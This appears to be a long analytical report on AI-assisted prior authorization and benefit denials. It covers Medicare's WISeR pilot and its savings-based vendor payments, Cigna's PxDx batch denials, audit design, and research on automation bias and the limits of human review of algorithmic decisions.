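Of the 6,700 flagged claims, 4,900 (73%) are honest. This is an example of what statisticians call the base-rate problem. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the honest claims produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the fraudulent ones.

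The vendor could truthfully advertise the program as 94.9% accurate, since it classifies 94,900 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The vendor might also have tested the same program on a file in which half the claims were fraudulent, where only about 5% of the flagged claims would be honest.

A flag on an honest claim becomes a wrongful denial only if the agency acts on it. If the agency freezes all 6,700 flagged claims, it stops 1,800 fraudulent ones and cuts off 4,900 honest people. An agency choosing such a system needs to know what share of honest claims the system flags, what share of its flags are wrong, and what happens to people whose claims are flagged.

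### What insurers now publish

Since March 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to post the previous year's prior authorization figures on their websites. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov marketplace plans, but not prescription drugs. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures of 14 large insurers.

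| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Overturn rate, standard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The median response time for a standard request was about a day in each market, much less than the roughly two weeks the rules then allowed. This supports insurers' claim that most answers are quick, but the median does not measure how long the slowest answers took.

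The 12% does not mean that Medicare Advantage denials jumped from 7.7% in a year. It covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of members rather than the number of requests. The difference matters because insurers require prior authorization for very different amounts of care, as KFF's 2024 data show:

| Insurer | Requests per 100 members | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
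|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but members of the two companies were about equally likely to face a denial. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it almost always grants, which adds paperwork without reducing the number of denials.

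Insurers do not have to publish the number of requests or appeals, so the new figures alone are not enough to calculate even a wide range like the one for 2024. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. Some insurers publish the counts voluntarily. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, for example, records 40,522 approvals among 42,983 non-urgent requests.

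The required figures also leave out the type of service and the reason for each denial. They don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, so nobody can use them to compare the two. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI. CMS has proposed that insurers publish counts and use standard denominators, but it has not proposed that they break the figures down by service.

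More detailed counts can lead to practical changes. In 2025, Massachusetts made insurers submit counts for each type of service. It then banned prior authorization for several types of care, including some with many requests and high approval rates, such as in-network physical therapy.

### Designing a sound audit

An auditor should draw a random sample from all refusals in a given period, including those nobody appealed. Refusals include partial denials, procedural denials, payments cut off during a stay, and requests the operator dismissed as incomplete. If the auditor leaves out dismissals, an operator can improve its results by relabeling denials as dismissals. The auditor should also link decisions about the same person, so that five denials during one nursing-home stay are not counted as five patients.

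The sample should also include some approvals. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, objected that HHS OIG's 2026 reports ignored wasteful care. It cited an earlier HHS OIG estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*). Reviewing approvals would show how many of them are wrongful. Mixing them with denials also lets the auditor hide the original decision from the reviewers, who might otherwise defer to it.

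Independent reviewers should judge each file twice, first using only the records the operator had at the time, then adding any they can obtain from the doctor or applicant. If a denial looks right at first but wrong with the added records, the operator needs a better way to collect evidence. If it was already wrong on the original file, the fault lies in the criteria, the software or the review.

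To learn whether software contributes to errors, the auditor needs a log showing which version was running in each case and whether it routed the file, recommended an answer or issued the decision. Even then, AI-assisted cases could have a higher error rate simply because they are harder. Randomly assigning similar cases to review with or without the software's recommendation would give a fairer comparison.

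An overall denial rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 12% of all requests for nursing-facility care in June 2024, but 40% of those for people who already lived in nursing homes. More of these residents may fail the criteria because they already receive some care. Only a review of their files could establish how much of the gap is due to wrongful denials. Operators should publish the results by type of service, contractor, disability, race, age and language, with the number of cases behind each percentage.

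Estimating the rate of wrongful denials separately for each group requires a larger sample. If about 13% of denials are wrongful, an auditor needs to review roughly 175 to estimate the rate within five percentage points. Doing this for ten groups would take about 1,750 denials, seven times the number of prior authorization denials that HHS OIG reviewed in 2022.

CMS does not yet routinely collect the data that would make such sampling easy. HHS OIG recommended in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that CMS regularly collect a record of each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled the request. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and its next update is due on December 7, 2026.

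## Paying reviewers from savings: Medicare's WISeR pilot

An audit can estimate how many denials are wrongful, but people still have to decide how many are acceptable. The right level of strictness depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but a company may choose its level based on how much of that harm it has to pay for. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the program behind the Ohio injection example, private companies earn a share of what the government saves when they deny a request.

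### When a denial is worth the risk

Suppose a reviewer judges that a request has probability *p* of meeting the criteria. A wrongful approval costs *A* and a wrongful denial costs *D*. Approving the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, because the approval is wrong only if the request is invalid. Denying it has an expected cost of *pD*. The denial costs less when *pD* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*A*, which gives a simple rule:

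deny only when *p* < *A* / (*A* + *D*)

If a wrongful denial does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval, then *A* = 1 and *D* = 9, and the threshold is 1/10. The reviewer should deny a request only if it has less than a 10% chance of being valid.

Now suppose the operator bears only a fraction *a* of the harm from a wrongful denial, and the patient bears the rest. The operator minimizes its own losses with a threshold of *A* / (*A* + *aD*). If *a* is 0.1, the threshold is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. A request with a 40% chance of being valid would then be denied, although it would pass under the first threshold. If *a* is zero, the threshold is 1, and the operator saves money by denying every request it is not certain is valid.

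*D* and *A* are hard to estimate. *D* includes pain and lost mobility, which have no agreed monetary value. *A* can include harm as well as money, since a patient who has a useless operation may suffer complications. If that risk raised *A* from 1 to 3, the right threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, so a reviewer should be stricter about risky treatments of doubtful benefit.

### What the pilot covers

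The pilot began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one vendor in each state, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) explains how the agency chose the services. The agency looked for treatments that other insurers already review and for which Medicare had published coverage criteria. It preferred elective treatments that doctors do not usually try first, so that a delay would do less harm. It avoided frequently repeated care, such as weekly physical therapy, and care with many linked parts, such as cancer treatment.

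CMS also wanted savings, so each service had to cost more than its review and be common or expensive enough to matter. Some services suited automation because a program could approve many of the requests with little human work.

The resulting list includes epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The 2025 plan also included deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for a narrowed spinal canal. Neither is among the 13 services that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, lists for her state in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*.

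If a doctor treats a patient without first requesting approval, the patient avoids a wait for treatment, but the vendor's review of the bill can take weeks or months, and the doctor may never be paid. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns that practices facing long payment holds may limit appointments, ask patients for deposits or stop offering a service. Patients could then lose access to care even though no one had formally denied it.

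The change for doctors is large because Medicare's regular contractors review less than 1% of bills by hand, according to a 2016 estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. CMS has considered exempting doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests, a practice called gold carding.

### How a denial earns money

CMS pays a vendor for a denial that stands, which the agency calls a "non-affirmation". To calculate the payment, CMS starts with Medicare's average payment in the region for bills that include the service, counting any related services on the same bill. It then discounts that amount, because the regular contractors would have denied some of those bills anyway, and pays the vendor a percentage of the remainder. The percentage can be as high as 20%, according to a legal complaint that Courthouse News quotes.

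Suppose the average bill is $1,000 and the regular contractors used to deny 3% of such bills. For each denial, CMS credits the vendor with $970 in savings, and at a 20% rate the vendor earns $194. It earns nothing for an approval. It also earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request the treatment, even though Medicare saves the same amount.

Several safeguards limit this incentive:

- A clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.
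- CMS pays only once for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days, however many times the vendor denies the request.
- If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year to see whether the denial stands. If the doctor gives the treatment anyway and wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back.
- Vendors pay for processing resubmissions themselves, according to a CMS question-and-answer document that Warren County, New Jersey, has posted. CMS argues that this rewards getting the first decision right.
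- CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and adjusts pay for quality. It can also demand corrections or remove a vendor from the pilot.

Taking back a payment cancels the profit from a wrongful denial but adds no fine. In the example, a vendor that loses an appeal returns $194 and ends up where it would have been if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the extra work. If nobody contests the denial, the vendor keeps the money. If doctors and patients get only one in ten wrongful denials reversed, the vendor keeps nine payments, worth $1,746, for each one it returns. Its other losses from a reversal would have to reach $1,746 before wrongful denials stopped being profitable.

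The quality adjustment is also fairly small. Poor scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained CMS's reporting guide. A vendor could offset a 10% cut with about 11% more denials that stand.

Audits and the threat of removal may be stronger deterrents, because an audit can catch wrongful denials that nobody appealed, and a vendor removed from the program loses years of income. The clinicians who review denials also have professional duties and licenses to protect. The arithmetic therefore shows that vendors have a financial incentive to deny care, but only a check of the case files could show whether they have acted on it.

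### What the AI does

CMS requires vendors to use "enhanced technologies", a term that covers AI, machine learning and simpler decision rules. Because a clinician must review every denial, only approvals can be fully automatic. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* describes the same arrangement in Washington.

Bair, a physician at Wills Eye Hospital in Philadelphia, points out that before a clinician sees a file, software could extract facts from the records, choose which requests need closer scrutiny, or flag the file as probably failing the criteria. The public does not know which of these tasks each vendor automates, or what data the vendor used to train its programs. Bair wants CMS to make vendors disclose this, and to require a structured record of the reasons for each denial. A separate question is whether a clinician's signature is an effective check on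 the software.

In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which cites Washington Post Intelligence. If physicians reviewed all of the other 38%, they approved about 58% of those requests.

This could mean that the first stage often misjudged valid requests, or that the software approved only the clearest cases and left the others to physicians, as CMS intended. Some doctors may also have supplied missing documents in the meantime.

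The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports that EFF contrasts the Texas figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage in its lawsuit. That comparison is weak evidence of wrongful denials, because CMS chose services for the pilot that it suspected doctors overuse, while Medicare Advantage plans also review many routine services.

### Letters to four of the six vendors

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors' offices. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces more than 800 further pages, published in October. The records are the government's, but the descriptions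 come from a critic, since EFF wants stricter legal limits on automated government decisions.

They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors in the first three months. Hanson reports what CMS wrote and how the companies answered.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
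| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal, due on January 5 and then on February 5, had missed both dates | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined a month late, and that the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | March 17: some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the released records |

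Zyter said that its process met the program's deadlines from February 28. It distinguished technical faults from clinical review, but this would have made little difference to a waiting patient, because a clinic that never receives an approval letter may postpone treatment just as it would after a denial.

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. It also ordered a plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit on decisions, according to Healthcare Dive. The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the vendors, and that it let them start before some could do the work. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

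According to EFF, the records show that two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. The Virtix result is consistent with its reported denial rate of 53% but does not confirm the exact figure.

Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because in the first months many offices did not yet know which documents to send, and some denied requests later succeeded. The share of patients whose requests were still denied after 120 days would be more useful.

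CMS has the data to calculate this. Think Global Health asked the vendors in Oklahoma and Texas about denial rates for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, and both referred the question to CMS. In June, members of Congress asked the agency for the main reasons requests were dismissed, the time from request to payment, and the number of denials that vendors reversed after talking to the doctor.

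### Longer waits in Washington

The most detailed figures on delays come from the Washington State Hospital Association, which surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. Procedures that had taken about two weeks now took four to eight weeks, according to Cantwell. The report describes these figures as the wait for approval in one place and the wait for the procedure in another. Traditional Medicare did not previously require approval for these services, so the two-week baseline is presumably the wait for the procedure.

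At the University of Washington's medical system, vendor responses took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections. Virtix says that after its three-day review, Medicare's regular contractor needs another 48 to 72 hours to assign a tracking number. Together, those steps take about six days, less than half of the average wait. The vendor's portal caused another delay by showing updates only to the employee who had submitted the request. If that person was away, colleagues could not see whether an answer had arrived.

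One patient in the report is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mail carrier with scoliosis. Virtix denied his epidural injection on March 4. Edgerly could not drive or leave the house, and he tried and failed to pay for the injection himself while his doctor contested the denial. Virtix approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, and after the injection he could walk again. The report does not explain why Virtix reversed its decision. The denial may have been a mistake or a response to an incomplete file, but the delay harmed him in either case.

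Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher, had been driving two and a half hours each way to Oklahoma City every few months for the same treatment. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later, Tahir reports.

The survey is small and covers one state in the program's first months. Its 16 hospitals belong to only three systems, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. The results come from hospitals that dislike the added work and a senator who opposes the pilot. CMS's own letters about late decisions make the delays credible, but they do not show how long patients were waiting by autumn.

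### How much treatment fell

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the Brown and Minnesota study of the pilot's early results in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a collection of more than 300 million electronic patient records, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services each month, from two years before the pilot to six months after it began. They compared the six pilot states with the other 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

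The comparison states show what would probably have happened without the pilot. In the raw figures Levin-Scherz gives, epidural injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. If the pilot states had previously given 1,000 injections a month, following the trend elsewhere would have raised that to 1,140. Instead it fell to 930, which is 18% below the expected number. The researchers' own estimate, from a fuller analysis, is 15%.

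| Service | First quarter | Second quarter | Whole six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 21% below expectation | 9% below | 15% below |
| Other targeted services | 21% below | 18% below | Nearly 20% below |

Neprash and Barnett also examined services that CMS had planned to include but left out, and found no significant change in their use. If something else had reduced treatment in the pilot states, such as a shortage of specialists, use of these services would probably have fallen too. In the raw figures, it fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, but this difference could be due to chance and is much smaller than the one for the targeted services. The result is good evidence that the pilot caused most of the decline in the targeted services.

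The effect on injections may have shrunk because vendors cleared their backlogs, so that patients who missed an injection in February received it in May. Doctors may also have learned which documents to send. If either explanation is right, part of the early drop came from delay and paperwork rather than from a judgment that the patient did not need the treatment. Barnett, a physician, said the extra work might produce "relatively little change in who gets care".

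The decline was more lasting for other services. These include expensive implants and operations, where the criteria may exclude more patients or doctors may find the paperwork harder. The published totals are not enough to separate these two explanations.

The researchers could not separate needed care from wasteful care, because a count of injections falls by one whether a vendor stops a useless injection or a patient like Edgerly gives up. CMS plans to watch for signs of unmet need, such as more surgery, pain medication prescriptions and emergency visits. Bair notes that billing data capture pain, mobility and quality of life poorly, and these matter most for several of the treatments, so someone would have to ask patients about them.

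### The case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor who gives more injections earns more. The vendors' incentive to deny at least partly offsets this. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The pilot leaves the coverage criteria unchanged, so vendors who apply them correctly deny only care that Medicare was never supposed to cover.

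Prior authorization can also benefit patients, because unnecessary surgery exposes them to infection and other complications. Levin-Scherz argues that requiring it for elective procedures without clear evidence of benefit can save money and protect patients from side effects. Bair wants much more disclosure but considers CMS's choice of services defensible and its safeguards meaningful.

Medicare's earlier experiments with prior authorization are also encouraging. When CMS introduced it for recurring ambulance rides, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Half-yearly spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and removal of excess abdominal skin, fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. CMS says prior authorization contributed to the decline, although the pandemic also disrupted elective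 care during those years.

On speed, CMS cites Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which tested an AI tool on hip and knee procedures and handled 88% of requests in real time. If a vendor in the pilot matched that rate, most patients would have no noticeable wait.

Results from the earlier Medicare programs support prior authorization more than paying reviewers from savings. The regular contractors ran those reviews, and CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing rather than for the result. The pilot has no group of vendors reviewing the same services for a flat fee, so it cannot show whether paying a share of the savings leads to better decisions or only to more denials. CMS could find out by paying some vendors a flat fee and others a share of the savings, then having independent clinicians check a random sample of each group's decisions.

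### Congress and the pilot's future

CMS launched the pilot through a notice in the *Federal Register* without sending it to Congress for review. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) that CMS should have sent it. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that vendors joined voluntarily. GAO answered that doctors in the six states had little choice, since they had to either request approval or treat the patient and have the vendor review the bill.

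GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regular contractors to the vendors. The contractors still issue the formal denial of a bill, but they must follow the vendor's decision. This transfer, together with the new technology and payment method, could change which bills Medicare pays. GAO was deciding whether CMS had to submit the notice, so it considered possible effects and did not examine whether any denials were wrongful.

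The Congressional Review Act, which GAO applied, lets Congress cancel a rule through a special procedure. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, tried to use it in July, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up his resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Opposition has come from Republicans as well as Democrats. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot or any similar program in traditional Medicare, according to Hanson. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

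The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending law. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program. CMS has kept the option to add more vendors, regions and services in later years.

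## What human review of a machine's denial achieves

The WISeR pilot relies on clinicians to stop vendors from issuing unjustified denials, and many states require a doctor to review any denial on medical grounds. But a reviewer can correct the software only under the right conditions. If the Ohio woman's file lacks a note about physical therapy, her reviewer needs time to read the whole file and a way to get the note from the other clinic. The reviewer must also know enough about spinal care to recognize an exception, and be free to approve the request without falling behind on a quota or annoying a manager.

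*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions. An exhausted reviewer may lack the self-control to keep checking, and one who mainly wants to clear the queue lacks fitting intentions.

Automation can also make reviewers less competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep their skills through practice, which AI is now taking over. If software approves every routine request, a new reviewer may see too few ordinary cases to recognize an unusual one.

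### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. The program reviews doctors' bills for inexpensive tests and procedures that patients have already received. Each bill has a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and Cigna has a list of the diagnoses for which it covers each procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure, the program pays the bill. If it isn't, the program sends the bill to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

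Former employees told the news organization ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum, that the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, estimating that 50 denials took 10 seconds. Internal records showed that the medical directors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

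Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, in 2010 to find savings, and he led the team that built PxDx. Reviewing and denying a claim individually could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay a small bill than to question it. PxDx removed most of that cost. Muney said the system targeted unneeded or harmful care, and that reviewing each claim by hand would require many more doctors.

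In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. Cigna estimated in another document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

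Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records, so the problem at that stage was the requirement for an earlier documented deficiency, not a failure to open his file.

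Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and leads to denials of less than 1% of all claims. It said that nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a refused payment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna added that the program uses no AI and resembles Medicare's code checks, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims because the savings go to employers and other clients.

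Much of this is a fair defense of the software, since PxDx is an ordinary fixed rule and a refused bill usually does less harm than refused treatment. The defense of the doctors' review is weaker. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Medicare's code checks do not reject payment on medical grounds, according to ProPublica, but van Terheyden received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying his test was not "medically necessary". A notice that the codes did not match would have described the decision more accurately.

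Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Debby Day, who reviewed claims there for 15 years, said managers pressed her to work too quickly because she cleared fewer cases than her colleagues, according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna* (2024). Day retired in 2022 after the company put her on a performance improvement program. Even doctors who aren't paid to deny claims can have a reason to deny them quickly, since approving a flagged claim usually means reading the file first.

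### How wrong advice affects people

More time would not necessarily protect a reviewer from automation bias. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to make decisions about criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make the decisions more accurate and that it widened racial disparities in some conditions.

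Newer experiments use language models. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food aid rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

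The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%, and those with the worst scored 57%. To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers examined 35 questions for which some participants had received a wrong one:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
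| Easy | 75% correct | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. The table includes only four easy questions, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain. Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy. These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so agency staff with a policy manual might do better.

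Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

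Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI assistant's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

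In 48 cases a physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support it. An insurance reviewer could be misled in a similar way if an AI-written denial cites a real page of the patient's file but misinterprets it.

### Rejecting correct advice

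People also ignore software when it is right. In the food aid experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot was always correct answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which the assistant offered the right one.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews earlier research which found that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Human discretion added errors and bias in these cases.

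Other reviewers have done much better. In a study of more than 32,000 medical scans, radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten, according to World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). That is more than 500 useful corrections, although the figure does not include errors that the radiologists and the tool shared. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists became less accurate by adopting its error in 12 of those cases, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026).

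These specialists could examine the image themselves, which may explain much of their success. The caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory of the rules. A doctor reviewing an insurance denial could have an even greater advantage over a program that reads only billing codes, but only if the doctor opens the patient's file.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He objects that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring a reviewer still makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the reviewer, who had little control over its design.

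Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed poor detective work, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Responsibility for PxDx denials was divided in a similar way. Executives approved the list that produced the denials, but a medical director's name appeared on the letter.

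AI advice raised average accuracy in most of the newer trials. This does little to answer Green, because the trials mainly show that software can improve a person's decisions, whereas oversight rules assume that a person can improve the software's. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, at least 20 points below the chatbots alone. Chanda and colleagues' assistant was right on 87.5% of the questions that three physicians had rated, slightly above the 82.6% that physicians scored with its help on the full set. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, also found that physicians using a language model did worse than the model alone. The radiologists are a counterexample, so Green's first objection is too broad as a general rule, but it fits many of the tasks that researchers have tested.

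Defenders of human oversight often claim less for it than the laws imply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one layer of a larger safety system that cannot address every risk. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes designing the rules to account for this. Green would also keep people involved, but he would require an agency to publish evidence that its algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human review works, then obtain public approval before using the algorithm. His proposal would also cover flaws that no case-by-case reviewer can fix, such as Robodebt's averaging of people's income.

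Green's evidence counts less against review in which the reviewer sees only proposed denials and can only uphold them or approve the request. A mistaken override then causes a wrongful approval, never a new wrongful denial. Even an unreliable reviewer can therefore reduce harm if wrongful denials are more harmful than wrongful approvals. The benefit disappears if the operator relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes and lets the software flag many more people.

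### What careful review costs

A medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, according to court testimony about the insurer Aetna that ProPublica cites. Over 2,000 working hours, that allows 12 minutes for each case.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a week (all figures here are invented). Software approves 8,000 and sends the other 2,000 to doctors, and 400 of these meet the criteria. Reviewing all 2,000 for 12 minutes each takes 400 hours, a week's work for ten full-time doctors. Suppose also that doctors who take 12 minutes recognize 80% of the valid requests, while rushed doctors recognize only 30%.

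| | Ten doctors | Four doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 12 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Valid requests approved | 320 | 120 |
| Wrongful denials | 80 | 280 |

The six extra doctors work 240 hours a week, which costs $36,000 at $150 an hour. They prevent 200 wrongful denials a week, at $180 each. This is small compared with the cost of most treatments that need prior authorization. But the insurer also has to pay for the 200 treatments, which gives it a second reason to employ only four doctors.

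Careful review makes less sense for very cheap services. Reviewing the 300,000 PxDx denials at 12 minutes each would have taken 60,000 hours, or about 180 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna could instead have asked for corrected codes, or paid the small bills as it used to.

### Designing a better review

Some proposals would prevent software from denying anyone. Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI-written summary or an AI recommendation to deny. In humanitarian aid, *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a program that ranks households and queues them for human review but can't reject any of them. Nobody has yet trained it on real data.

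A ban on automated denials is not enough by itself. By Cigna's account, PxDx already complied with such a ban, since the software paid matching claims and medical directors handled the others. Even without a written recommendation, a reviewer knows that the software did not approve the files in the queue. An insurer can weaken this signal by adding to the queue some files that the software would have approved.

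**Uncertain cases go to a person.** The software handles the requests it scores as clear. This saves reviewers' time but works only if the software scores doubtful cases as doubtful. In the South Korean cancer drug test, language models often treated a missing fact as if it were in the record, so a system that relied on their answers would have treated many doubtful cases as clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a person also decide cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. An insurer could, for example, require full review before ending any nursing-facility stay, whatever the score.

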